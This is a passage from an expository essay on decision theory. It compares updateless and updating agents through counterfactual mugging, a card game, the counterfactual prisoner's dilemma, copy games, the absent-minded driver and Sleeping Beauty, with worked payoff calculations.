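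This also means that paying can lose money on average even when Omega has a good overall record. Suppose 95% of people would pay and Omega predicts that everybody will. It is right 95% of the time, but refusers get the $10,000 as often as payers do, so paying costs $50 on average. If Omega is right about payers with probability *a* and about refusers with probability *b*, the condition becomes (*a* + *b* − 1)*G* > *C*. An Omega who always predicts payment has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, which makes the left side zero.

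The value of paying also depends on who else might be making predictions. One commenter invents No-mega, who asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent has a box that releases No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise. The policy of paying Omega is then worth 4,950(1 − *p*) and the policy of refusing is worth 10,000*p*, so paying is better only if *p* is below 99/299, or about 33%. (Another commenter gets 9/29, or about 31%, by in effect setting the payment at $1,000.)

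Nesov's defenders reply that in his problem Omega has actually appeared, while No-mega is only imagined. An updating agent can use this reply, but an updateless agent can't, because its policy has to be the best one by the probabilities it held before meeting anybody. It can still pay if those probabilities made Omega sufficiently more likely than No-mega. One participant thinks they would, because "I meet Omega" is a much less specific possibility than "I meet Omega while No-mega watches to see whether I refuse". But this is a claim about a particular prior, and the expected-value calculation for the coin flip doesn't establish it.

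### Keeping a secret at cards

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a card game with the same structure as counterfactual mugging, but without the coin-tossing predictor's strange offer, which can look like a trick.

Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability *p* that the card is high. Alice loses *p*² dollars whichever card she has, so she wants Bob to think it is low. Bob loses *p*² dollars if the card is low and (1 − *p*)² dollars if it is high. He therefore minimizes his expected loss by stating the probability he actually believes. Bob sits in another room and can't see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she thinks. They play only once.

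Alice looks at her card and finds that it is low. If she shows it, Bob says zero and she loses nothing, which is the best result she could have. But if she would show a low card, Bob can infer from her silence that she holds a high one. Her four policies cost:

| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show only a low card | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
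| Show only a high card | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Show either card | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Never show | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |

Bob's estimate stays at one half only if Alice stays silent with both cards. An updateless Alice does this and accepts a certain loss of 25 cents, even when she holds the low card and could lose nothing by showing it. An updating Alice shows the low card, because that beats silence whatever Bob expects of her. This policy costs her a dollar when she draws the high card, which happens half the time.

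Alice can't improve on silence by showing the low card only occasionally. As long as Bob understands her policy, his stated probability averages one half over the two cards, and her average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[p^2] = \tfrac{1}{4} + \mathrm{Var}(p)$$

The variance measures how much Bob's estimate changes with the card. Any information he gets about the card makes the variance positive, so everything he learns adds to Alice's expected loss, including what he learns when the card is good for her. An official who refuses to confirm or deny a rumor only when it is true has the same problem, because the refusal reveals that the rumor is true.

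Demski and Garrabrant call the game equivalent to counterfactual mugging. The low card corresponds to tails, where silence costs Alice 25 cents, and the high card to heads, where being someone who stays silent with either card saves her 75 cents. Averaged over the two cards, she saves 25 cents, which is the gap between the average losses in the table.

Bob is still a modest predictor, since his estimate has to depend on how Alice would actually play. If he answered one half to any silence regardless of how she plays, showing only low cards would cost her an average of 12.5 cents, and she would do better to show them. Suppose instead that he judges correctly with probability *q* whether she is the type who shows low cards, and then acts as though his judgment were certain. Silence costs Alice an average of 0.25*q* + (1 − *q*) dollars, and showing low cards costs half of [*q* + 0.25(1 − *q*)].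 Silence is better only if *q* exceeds 7/9, or about 78%. Bob has to be much more accurate than Nesov's Omega because the saving is only three times the cost, instead of a hundred times, and because Alice loses a full dollar with either card if she stays silent and he misjudges her. The game therefore requires an opponent who knows Alice fairly well, though not one with supernatural foresight.

### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

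People who refuse to pay Omega often argue that the coin didn't land heads, so what would have happened after heads is irrelevant. Chris Leong and a forum participant known as cousin_it independently devised the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma to test this argument. Omega again tosses a fair coin and tells the agent the result, but now it asks for $100 either way. It then pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed on the other side.

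| Policy | If heads | If tails | Prior value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay on tails only | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse on both | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The payoffs have the form of a prisoner's dilemma between the agent who sees heads and the agent who sees tails. Whichever way the coin lands, an agent who disregards the other branch refuses to pay and gets nothing, while an updateless agent gets $9,900. In Nesov's problem, refusing leaves the agent better off if the coin lands tails, but here it leaves the agent worse off either way. Leong concludes that an agent has to evaluate policies rather than single acts.

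One can resist his conclusion by treating the agent's two possible decisions as linked, as they are for copies in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. If the same procedure makes both decisions and the result of the coin toss doesn't affect it, an agent who pays on heads would also have paid on tails, so paying earns it $10,000 in the real world. An updating FDT agent can reason this way without caring about what happens in the branch that didn't occur. It then pays in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma but still refuses in the original mugging, where no such link could earn it any money.

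Leong responds by making the two sides different. If Omega asks for $100 on heads and $200 on tails, an agent who pays on heads might not pay on tails, so it can't assume that the decisions match. He thinks the agent must then consider both decisions together, as parts of a policy.

But comparing policies isn't enough by itself. Suppose an agent sees heads, conditions on it, and picks the policy that now looks best. That policy is to refuse on heads and pay on tails, which yields $10,000 when the coin has landed heads. Had the agent seen tails, it would have refused by the same reasoning. It therefore refuses whatever it sees and gets nothing. This is an example of MacDermott and colleagues' point about agents that compare policies but still condition on what they observe. To collect the $9,900, the agent needs either a link between its two decisions or a willingness to use the prior.

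The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma combines two counterfactual muggings, one in each direction. Each payment costs $100 in the branch where the agent makes it and brings $10,000 in the other branch, so each adds $4,950 to the prior expected value. An updateless agent pays in both branches because each payment is worthwhile on its own. Someone who doubts that reasoning can still prefer the policy of paying, because each branch gets back far more than it gives up. They don't have to decide how much a branch that didn't happen should matter. This second reason doesn't carry over to Nesov's original problem, where the branch that pays gets nothing back.

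Nesov's agent gets nothing back after tails. Leong accepts that someone can consistently refuse to pay in this problem but pay in the symmetrical one, the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. His argument counts against always ignoring the other branches, since anyone who does so gets nothing whichever way the coin lands, but not against considering them only when that improves the result in the real branch. Someone who takes this narrower position refuses Nesov's Omega and loses nothing in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma.

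### Who receives the gain

Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* makes roughly this distinction. In "all-upside" cases, the agent does better in the situation it is actually in by deciding from its earlier point of view. His example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can calculate the predictor's forecast for itself. In "mixed-upside" cases such as counterfactual mugging, the gain goes to other possible selves that the deciding agent no longer believes are real.

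The first commenter to reply to Demski disputes this description, arguing that the gain goes to a different possible self in both kinds of case. Even with the transparent boxes, an agent who sees the million benefits from the policy of leaving the $1,000 only in the sense that an agent with a different policy would have seen an empty box. According to the commenter, the cases differ in whether the agent can prevent its own situation from arising by choosing differently. It can in an all-upside case, but an agent facing Nesov's Omega after tails will exist whether it pays or refuses.

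Demski agrees and restates his distinction in terms of which possibilities a policy rules out. An all-upside policy removes possibilities in a way that is definitely an improvement, whereas a mixed-upside policy gambles. This version doesn't require anyone to say which possible self receives the money. It is enough to fix whatever the agent can't influence, such as the coin or the card, and compare the policies under each possibility, assuming a perfect predictor (or, in the card game, a Bob who knows Alice's policy):

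| Problem | Updateless agent | Updating agent |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent boxes | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Counterfactual prisoner's dilemma | heads $9,900, tails $9,900 | heads $0, tails $0 |
| Counterfactual mugging | heads $10,000, tails −$100 | heads $0, tails $0 |
| Card game | high −$0.25, low −$0.25 | high −$1, low $0 |

The updateless agent does better under every possibility in the first two problems. In the mugging and the card game, it does better under one possibility and worse under the other.

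Errors by the predictor make this distinction less clear. If she is right only 99% of the time, leaving the $1,000 in the transparent boxes becomes a gamble, though an excellent one, and taking Left in Bomb is a gamble of the same kind. Someone who one-boxes against a fallible predictor has therefore already accepted a loss in one possible case for a gain in another. The mugging still differs, because an agent looking at a full box can't tell whether the predictor has erred without considering what it is about to do, while an agent facing Omega knows how the coin landed whatever it does.

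The distinction also affects how much rests on the prior. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, paying on both sides yields $9,900 even with a coin that nearly always lands tails, so agents who disagree about the coin can agree about the policy. In the mugging, if the prior probability of heads is *h* and Omega is perfect, paying is worth

$$10{,}000h - 100(1-h)$$

which is positive only if *h* exceeds 1/101, or just under 1%. An updateless agent whose prior gives heads a 2% chance values the policy of paying at $102 and hands over the money. Another whose prior gives heads half a percent values it at −$49.50 and refuses. Both have now seen the coin land tails, and they agree about everything that will happen if they pay. Demski accordingly calls the claim that paying has the higher expected value quite subjective.

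He infers that a decision theory might handle the two kinds of case by different means. He says a theory can succeed in all-upside cases without paying in counterfactual mugging, but he doubts that any natural theory would pay in counterfactual mugging and fail in all-upside cases. The all-upside cases allow fairly objective guarantees, while he expects cases like counterfactual mugging to require compromise, particularly when the "coin" is a mathematical fact such as a digit of pi and it is unclear which prior the agent should use.

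## Games between copies that are told their roles

In counterfactual mugging, the agent learns how a coin landed. An agent can also learn which player it is, which matters most when the other player is its copy. In the copy version of the prisoner's dilemma, neither player observes anything, so an FDT agent can treat both moves as one output and cooperate. Once each copy knows its role, they have different information, and it is less clear that the agent can still treat their moves as one output.

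### The guard and the inmate

*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* describes a game of this kind. Someone clones a deterministic agent, makes one copy the guard and the other the inmate at random, and tells each copy its role. They can't communicate. The inmate's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| Inmate cooperates | 3, 4 | −5, 6 |
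| Inmate defects | 5, −4 | −1, 0 |

The guard always gets 1 more than the inmate would in the same position, which doesn't affect the incentives. In either role, defecting raises a player's payoff by 2 if the other player cooperates and by 4 if the other defects.

Before the copies learn their roles, each has an even chance of either one. If both follow the same policy, the prior values are:

| Policy | Payoff as inmate | Payoff as guard | Prior value |
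|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate in both roles | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Cooperate only as inmate | −5 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Cooperate only as guard | 5 | −4 | 0.5 |
| Defect in both roles | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |

An agent that chooses its policy beforehand therefore cooperates. Whichever role it gets, it does better by 4 than an agent that always defects.

FDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares formulated it in 2017, seems to lead to defection. Leaving out the inputs that stay the same throughout, their formula is

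$$\mathrm{FDT}(x) = \underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; \mathbb{E}\left[V \mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{FDT}(x) = a)\right]$$

Here *x* is what the agent has observed and *V* is its payoff. The "do" means that the agent sets one variable in its model of the world, recalculates whatever depends on it, and leaves everything else alone. That variable is FDT's output for the observation *x*, so an agent that hears "guard" sets a different variable from an agent that hears "inmate".

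The guard's model contains both variables, but the guard sets only its own. Neither variable depends on the other, because a function can give different outputs for different inputs. The guard therefore holds the inmate's move fixed, with some probability *p* that the inmate cooperates. Cooperating is worth 4*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 8*p* − 4 to the guard, and defecting is worth 6*p*. Defecting is better by 4 − 2*p*, which is always at least 2. The inmate does the same calculation with its own payoffs, finds the same difference, and defects too. The guard gets 0 and the inmate gets −1.

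*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* argues that setting the guard's output would not affect the inmate's, even if both came from a common source, such as a more general computation about how to play games like this. Setting a variable with "do" cuts it off from whatever normally determines it, so a change to the guard's output doesn't reach the common source or, through it, the inmate's output. An EDT agent would instead condition on the guard's cooperation, which does carry information along that path. To change both outputs, an FDT agent would have to set the common source itself, which amounts to choosing a policy.

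This would be an awkward result for Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect the correct decision theory to endorse its own use. They fault CDT because a CDT agent that could modify itself would stop using CDT in future dilemmas. An agent that expected to play the guard and inmate game would likewise prefer a policy of cooperating in both roles to the 2017 formula.

Menotim, a commenter on the post, pointed to a footnote in the 2017 paper where Yudkowsky and Soares say that their preferred version of FDT compares policies instead of acts. They say this makes a difference in some dilemmas with several agents, but not in the ones they discuss. That version cooperates because it sets one variable, the policy, on which both copies' outputs depend. The post's author accepted the correction and added a note that the criticism applies to the formula in the paper but not necessarily to the preferred version.

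Even the published formula leads to defection only if *V* is the guard's payoff alone, which requires the agent to stop counting the inmate's payoff once it learns that it is the guard. The post assumes that FDT evaluates outcomes without updating. If the agent's model therefore leaves open which role it has, the output for "guard" determines both what the agent does if it is the guard and what its copy does if the agent is the inmate. *V* is then the average of the two payoffs. Cooperation by the guard raises this average from 0.5 to 3.5 if the inmate cooperates, and from −0.5 to 0.5 if the inmate defects. The same holds for the inmate's output, so the agent cooperates in both roles without comparing whole policies.

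### Two copies that must give different answers

Wei Dai had already found a flaw in his own theory that doesn't depend on whose payoff the agent counts. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, formally describes the original version, UDT 1.0. When the algorithm receives an input, it estimates how the world would go if it returned each possible output for that input, then returns the output with the highest expected utility. Dai had assumed that choosing the best output for each input would produce the best overall strategy, since the algorithm takes account of the links between its copies.

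His counterexample has two copies, labeled 1 and 2. Each must answer A or B without communicating. If their answers differ, each gets $10; otherwise, neither gets anything. Both copies want the largest total, so they have no conflict of interest.

Copy 1 has to work out what would happen if the algorithm answered A on input 1. This depends on the answer to input 2, and A and B are interchangeable under the rules. If copy 1 thinks the other copy is equally likely to give either answer, A and B each have an expected total of $10. If it thinks the other copy will answer as it does, each has an expected total of $0. The options tie in both cases, so if the algorithm breaks ties alphabetically, both copies answer A and get nothing.

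UDT 1.1 repairs this by setting the label aside at first and comparing complete mappings from labels to answers:

| Answer on label 1 | Answer on label 2 | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two mappings still tie, but the tie is now harmless because both copies run the same calculation before looking at their labels. An alphabetical tie-breaking rule leads both to the second row, so copy 1 answers A and copy 2 answers B.

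One defender of UDT 1.0 replied that it can also solve the problem if it has the right estimates. If copy 1 expects copy 2 to answer B, it will answer A, and if copy 2 expects copy 1 to answer A, it will answer B. A critic called this cheating, because whoever supplies those estimates has already worked out the strategy. The defender answered that Dai doesn't explain where the algorithm's estimates come from either. That is true of both versions, but UDT 1.1 can find the strategy from the payoffs alone, while UDT 1.0 needs the copies to happen to have compatible expectations about each other.

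UDT 1.0 can also settle on an inferior outcome when no options tie. Suppose two players in separate rooms each win $100 if both press button 1, $200 if both press button 2, and nothing otherwise. A player that treats the other's choice as independent of its own will press button 2 only if it thinks the other has more than a one-in-three chance of doing so. If each expects the other to press button 1, both press it, and both expectations are correct. Choosing a policy for both players avoids this outcome.

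Choosing a policy instead of a single act means comparing more options. With two possible acts and two labels there are four policies, but with two acts and 20 possible observations there are more than a million. The copies also need the same code and preferences, since otherwise they may not settle on the same policy.

### Agents that are similar but not identical

A defender of updateless EDT argues that the last condition is a serious weakness for FDT, even in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where nobody has a role. Real agents can't carry out all the calculations FDT requires, so they have to approximate it. Two agents will probably do so differently, depending on their computing power and the shortcuts they take, and will then be running different algorithms. Even if both approximations derive from the same ideal theory, setting the output of one doesn't change the output of the other,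 just as setting the guard's output doesn't change the inmate's. Each agent therefore takes the other's move as given and defects.

In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, two agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose each agent does what the ideal theory recommends 90% of the time, with independent errors, and that neither knows which move the theory recommends, so both give the two moves even odds. Their moves then match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). An updateless EDT agent treats its own move as evidence about the other's, so it expects 2.46 from cooperating and 1.72 from defecting, and cooperates. An FDT agent that sets only its own output leaves the other's chance of cooperating at 50%, so it expects 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, and defects.

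The two agents might happen to use exactly the same approximation, in which case setting one output would set both. Let *r* be the probability of this, and let *p* be the probability that the other agent cooperates if the algorithms differ. Cooperating is then better for the FDT agent when

$$r > \frac{1+p}{3+p}$$

The threshold lies between one third and one half. The critic doubts that *r* would be large enough, because there are many ways to approximate a decision theory and the slightest difference between two approximations breaks the link.

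One reply is that this takes the rules for drawing such models too seriously. An agent includes a variable for its procedure's output because doing so helps it predict what will happen when it decides, and the history of its software doesn't dictate which variables the model must contain. If two somewhat different programs reliably give the same answer to a simple game, an agent can represent both answers with one variable. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise allow their two calculators to differ in design, and they hold that imperfections in a predictor's model weaken the predictor's dependence on the agent but don't eliminate it.

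The calculator comparison works well if both agents get the prisoner's dilemma exactly right and only approximate the theory on harder problems. The critic finds this somewhat realistic but still thinks the resulting cooperation would be fragile. The reply about modeling covers more cases, but it needs a limit. If an agent represented any two correlated things with a single variable, it would treat the smoking lesion like a predictor and give up smoking for no benefit. An FDT agent has to count a similar reasoner as running its procedure without counting everything correlated with its choice.

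### Giving to the other copy

Cooperating in both roles benefits both the guard and the inmate. A policy can also help one copy at the expense of the other. Suppose someone copies an agent and tells one copy that it is A and the other that it is B. A can give up 1 so that B gains 10, while B has nothing to decide. Before learning its role, each copy values the policy of giving at

$$0.5 \times (-1) + 0.5 \times 10 = 4.5$$

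An updateless agent therefore gives when it learns that it is A, even though it knows by then that it will lose 1 and get nothing back. A link between the copies' decisions can't help A, because B has no decision to make.

Counterfactual mugging has the same pattern, in which one possible self pays and another gains more. But someone who refuses to pay Omega can say that the coin didn't land heads, so nobody receives the $10,000. A can't say this about B, who exists and will get the 10. A's reason for refusing has to be that B's payoff is not A's.

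Whether updating makes any difference therefore depends on what the agent cares about:

| What the agent cares about | Value of giving before it learns its role | Value of giving once it knows it is A |
|---|---|---|
| Its own payoff | 4.5 | −1 |
| The sum of both payoffs | 9 | 9 |

An agent that cares equally about both copies gives whether or not it updates, so it can update and still get the supposed benefit of being updateless. The two rules lead to different choices only when the agent is selfish. Stuart Armstrong, whose anthropic decision theory deals with problems involving copies, accordingly treats games in which the copies care about each other to different degrees as different problems. He claims only that following his theory makes certain gains possible, not that it is the ideal theory.

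### Values that refer to "me"

Values are indexical if what they favor depends on who holds them. If both copies want "my payoff" to be high, A wants a high payoff for A and B wants one for B. Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* asks how an agent could have such values. A comment beneath it describes a case much like the game between A and B. An egoist is about to be copied, and one copy will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other. Before the copying, the egoist expects 1 unit on average if the chooser is generous and half a unit if it is selfish, so it wants the chooser to be generous. Afterwards, the chooser takes the 1 unit for itself. The egoist would therefore want to change itself into a different kind of agent before it is copied.

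Dai describes three ways to design a selfish agent. The first gives it a utility function that depends on its own perceptions, so that it cares only about what it experiences. The second gives it a fixed utility function over states of the world, which includes a description of the agent detailed enough to single it out. The third makes the agent care about everyone at first, then stop caring, after each observation, about anyone who hasn't made the same one. In the game with A and B, an agent of the third kind would value both payoffs until it heard "you are A", and would then value only A's.

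Agents with the first and third designs both refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, and Dai points out that neither is reflectively consistent, meaning each would want to change itself if it could. The second design avoids this, but Dai thinks it can't describe how humans start out, since nobody is born with a detailed self-description. One commenter sees no mystery here, because people are connected only to their own nervous systems and feel only their own pains. Dai replies that this is the first design and has the same problems. Another commenter suggests that a brain needs only a way of pointing to itself, much as a memory address refers to whatever the computer using it has stored there. This could explain how a person can be selfish without a full self-description, but there would still be a conflict after copying, because the same pointer in two brains refers to two different people.

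UDT fits the second design. Its utility function can't change with what the agent observes, but it needn't value all copies equally. If it gives A's payoff a weight of *w*<sub>A</sub> and B's a weight of *w*<sub>B</sub>, A will give whenever 10*w*<sub>B</sub> exceeds *w*<sub>A</sub>. If it values A 20 times as much as B, A will therefore refuse. B would agree with that weighting because it has the same utility function, whereas two copies of a selfish human would disagree because each would favor itself.

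In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai says that UDT "solves" the problem only by assuming that the agent has no indexical values. Humans seem to have them, and his list of open problems begins with what to do about this. He adds that he isn't sure UDT is on the right track. An agent with indexical values has a reason to refuse to give as A, since giving leaves it with less of what it now wants.

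The egoist's wish to change itself before copying is a stronger argument for giving, but some participants in these discussions doubt that every selfish agent would have this wish. Such an agent might value being selfish, or want its future versions to be free to pursue their own interests. One objection is that an agent can't coherently want copy A to care only about A and copy B to care only about B unless it cares more about how its copies make decisions than about what happens to them. That preference would be unusual but possible.

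An agent of the third kind that wanted to become consistent could freeze its current values. Dai notes that a human might instead decide that the changes in her values were a mistake and try to rewind them. If she rewound them to before her first observation, she would no longer be selfish. He leaves open whether to freeze such values, rewind them, or keep an inconsistent decision theory because one prefers a way of deciding that isn't too alien. In the game with A and B, an agent that freezes its values before learning its role will give when it turns out to be A. If it freezes them afterwards, it will refuse even if it then adopts UDT, because B's payoff no longer counts in its utility function.

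## Whether an updating agent can reach the same policy

The guard and the inmate each know which copy they are. But in other cases an agent may not know which copy it is, or whether it is deciding for the first or second time. It needs a belief about its position before it can work out what an act is worth. With the right belief, an updating agent can sometimes choose the same policy as an updateless agent.

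### The absent-minded driver

The standard example comes from *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997). A man sits in a bar planning his drive home. If he leaves the highway at the first junction, he ends up in a disastrous area, worth 0 to him. If he leaves at the second, he gets home, worth 4. If he passes both, he has to spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The junctions look alike, and on reaching one he can't remember whether he has already passed another. He knows this in the bar, but he has no way to keep count.

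He can't plan to continue at one junction and exit at the other, so any plan has to treat both alike. Always exiting is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1. He does better by leaving it to chance. If he continues with probability *p* at each junction, he gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reaches the motel with probability *p*², so the prior value is

$$V(p) = 4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2$$

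Tossing a fair coin at each junction is worth 1.25. The best policy is to continue with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3. (Piccione and Rubinstein prove that randomizing is never strictly best in a one-player problem unless the player can meet the same situation twice without noticing.)

Suppose the driver planned always to continue. When he reaches a junction, he assigns probability one half to being at each of the two, so exiting looks worth 2, twice what his plan yields. His preferences haven't changed, and he has learned nothing, since he was already certain in the bar that he would reach a junction. Piccione and Rubinstein see a conflict here between two reasonable principles. The first is that an optimal plan needs no rechecking unless one's information or preferences change. The second is that one should always maximize expected payoff given one's current beliefs.

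Randomizing doesn't remove the conflict. Out of 900 trips that follow the best policy, all 900 reach the first junction and 600 reach the second. A driver at a junction can therefore give the first one a probability of 900/1,500, or 3/5. If he now picks a new probability of continuing for the rest of the trip, its value appears to be

$$0.6\,(4p - 3p^2) + 0.4\,(4 - 3p)$$

The driver's expected payoff is greatest at *p* = 1/3, where it equals 1.8, compared with 1.6 if he keeps to 2/3. But a driver who reasons like this will do so at both junctions, and continuing with probability 1/3 has a prior value of only 1. Revising his beliefs to fit the new policy and calculating again doesn't help either. Under this method, he would keep his current probability only if it were 4/9, which has a prior value of about 1.19.

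### Changing one act at a time

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) replied that the driver is mistaken about what he can decide. At a junction he chooses only what to do there, so he should treat his action at the other junction as fixed at whatever he expects it to be.

Suppose he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other junction. Exiting now yields 0 if he is at the first junction and 4 if he is at the second, so it is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If he continues at the first junction, he will reach the second, where he averages 2. If he continues at the second, he gets 1. Continuing is also worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. In their own paper, Piccione and Rubinstein also reconcile the plan with the later choice by treating the driver at different moments as separate decision-makers.

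The agreement isn't a coincidence of the payoffs. For a driver who expects to continue with probability *p*, the first junction has a probability of 1/(1 + *p*), and the advantage of continuing over exiting is

$$\frac{4 - 2p}{1+p} - \frac{4p}{1+p} = \frac{4 - 6p}{1+p}$$

The numerator, 4 − 6*p*, is the slope of the prior value 4*p* − 3*p*². So the driver wants to continue more often exactly when doing so would raise the prior value, and he wants no change only at *p* = 2/3.

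The figure of 1.6 is higher than the trip's average payoff, which is 4/3. Of the 900 trips, 300 end in the disastrous area, 200 at home and 400 at the motel, for a total payoff of 1,200. A driver who estimates his payoff from the junction in front of him counts the 600 longer trips twice, because each contains two junctions. Those are also the trips that end well, so counting them twice raises his estimate, but it doesn't change which act is best.

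### Two rules for self-locating belief

The driver's probability of 3/5 depends on a rule for dividing belief among positions he can't tell apart. Philosophers usually discuss such rules using the Sleeping Beauty problem. An experimenter puts Beauty to sleep and tosses a fair coin. He wakes her once if it lands heads and twice if tails, and he erases her memory of the first awakening before the second. When she wakes, what probability should she assign to heads?

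Under the self-indication rule, or "thirding", an agent gives each position a probability in proportion to how often it expects someone in its situation to occupy that position. There are three equally frequent positions, so heads gets 1/3. Under the self-sampling rule, or "halving", the agent first gives each branch its prior probability and then divides that equally among the positions within the branch. Heads keeps its 1/2, and each awakening after tails gets 1/4. (Self-sampling has several versions. This one counts only positions where the agent would see what it sees now.)

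The driver's probability of 3/5 for being at the first junction follows the self-indication rule. Under self-sampling, a driver who expects to continue with probability 2/3 would instead give the first junction a probability of 2/3. Exiting would then be worth 4/3 and continuing 5/3, so a CDT driver would abandon the best policy and settle at continuing about 74% of the time, which is worth 1.316 instead of 1.333. The loss is small here, but under self-sampling the slope of the prior value no longer determines which act is best.

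An environment is memoryless if the agent's act can depend only on its present observation. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that in any such environment, every policy with the highest prior value is one that a CDT agent using self-indication could follow. UDT picks a policy with the highest prior value, so every UDT policy in a memoryless environment is also a CDT policy under self-indication.

To see why, suppose an agent following the best policy shifts a tiny amount of probability from one act to another whenever it makes a certain observation. The effect on the prior value is the sum, over all the positions where it makes that observation, of how often it is there times what it gains by switching there. Switching twice in one history is rare enough to ignore. Self-indication weights those positions by the same frequencies. So if CDT found an improvement, the shift would raise the prior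 value, and the policy couldn't have been the best.

### Policies that are stable but not best

A policy is ratifiable if an agent who expects to follow it sees no better act. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) proves that any game of this kind has at least one policy that is ratifiable for a CDT agent using self-indication. A game may have several such policies, and some can be bad.

Suppose the driver instead gets 1 at the first exit, 0 at the second and 2 at the end of the highway. Before he sets out, continuing with probability *p* is worth 1 − *p* + 2*p*², so he should always continue and get 2. But a driver who expects always to exit is certain that he is at the first junction. He thinks that if he continued, he would exit at the next one and get 0, so he exits and gets 1. A driver who continues a quarter of the time has no reason to change his policy either, because he is indifferent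 between exiting and continuing at every junction, even though his policy is worth only 0.875, less than any other.

Bomb has the same structure if the predictor works by simulation. The agent might be the simulation, but this possibility gives it a strong reason to take Left only if it already expects to take Left.

An updateless agent avoids these traps by comparing whole policies, as in the game with two buttons. A CDT agent has to rely on its expectations about its other acts, which can be strange. *Imperfect-Recall Games* gives an example with the original payoffs. A driver who expects always to exit thinks that if he continued just this once, he would exit at the second junction and be certain to get home, even though no policy guarantees that.

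### Why EDT counts the copies twice

If Beauty follows EDT, she takes accepting a bet on one awakening as evidence that she also accepts it on any other, so she doesn't hold her other decisions fixed. Combined with self-indication, this makes her double-count the branch with two awakenings.

Suppose that at each awakening a bookmaker offers a bet that pays $1 if the coin landed tails and costs $3 if it landed heads. The policy of accepting has a prior value of 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −$0.50. The four combinations of theory and rule value it as follows:

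| Theory and rule | Probability of tails | Winnings counted if tails | Value of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with self-indication | 2/3 | $1 | −$0.33 |
| EDT with self-indication | 2/3 | $2 | +$0.33 |
| CDT with self-sampling | 1/2 | $1 | −$1.00 |
| EDT with self-sampling | 1/2 | $2 | −$0.50 |

EDT with self-indication accepts the bet because the second awakening both raises the probability of tails from 1/2 to 2/3 and doubles the winnings on tails. The bookmaker can guarantee a profit by offering another bet before the experiment, which pays $2.50 on heads and costs $2.25 on tails. Beauty assigns heads and tails equal probability at that point, so she expects to gain 12.5 cents and takes it. If the coin lands heads, she wins $2.50 and loses $3, for a net loss of 50 cents. If it lands tails, she loses $2.25 and wins $2, for a net loss of 25 cents.

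An agent that uses CDT with self-sampling makes the opposite mistake by leaving out the second awakening. If the cost on heads were $1.50, accepting would have a prior value of 25 cents, but the agent would value it at −25 cents and refuse.

CDT therefore pairs naturally with self-indication, and EDT with self-sampling. EDT works with self-sampling because dividing a branch's probability among the agent's copies in that branch cancels the effect of deciding for all of them. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) studies these two pairings.

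The cancellation fails if the copies see different things but still make the same choice. Suppose Beauty wakes once in a red room and once in a blue room after tails, but only once, in one of the two rooms at random, after heads. When she sees red, even self-sampling gives tails a probability of 2/3, because she had only an even chance of a red room after heads. If she treats her choice as evidence of what she does in the blue room, she again doubles the winnings and accepts the losing bet. Conitzer showed in 2015 that EDT agents can lose money in this way whichever rule they use.

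An updateless agent doesn't need either rule. In cousin_it (2010), *Another attempt to explain UDT*, Beauty can act as though there were no fact about which day it is until she learns it: "You're all your copies at once." She counts each awakening once, weights it by the prior probability of its branch, and values the bet at −$0.50 in rooms of any color. (Some people adopt UDT partly to avoid losses of this kind.)

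### Being the predictor's simulation

If a predictor works by simulating the agent, an agent facing Newcomb's boxes has the same uncertainty as the driver. It could be the real agent or the simulation whose choice determines whether the predictor puts the million in the opaque box. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the statistician Radford Neal are among those who have argued that this uncertainty gives a CDT agent a reason to take one box.

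*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, by Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, sets out the calculation. If the agent is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to add $1,000,000. If it is real, taking one box costs $1,000. With a probability of one half for each, one-boxing is better by

$$0.5 \times 1{,}000{,}000 - 0.5 \times 1{,}000 = \$499{,}500$$

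The rule for self-locating belief matters once the predictor is fallible. The 75% accurate predictor described earlier simulates the agent half the time and otherwise guesses. Self-indication gives the agent a probability of 1/3 of being the simulation, and self-sampling gives 1/4. With either rule, a CDT agent one-boxes when the prize is a million. One-boxing has the higher prior expected value whenever the prize is more than twice the sure $1,000, and a CDT agent using self-indication switches to one-boxing at that same threshold. With self-sampling, it switches only when the prize is more than three times the sure amount. For a prize of $2,500, it would therefore take both boxes, which has a prior expected value of $1,625, compared with $1,875 for one-boxing.

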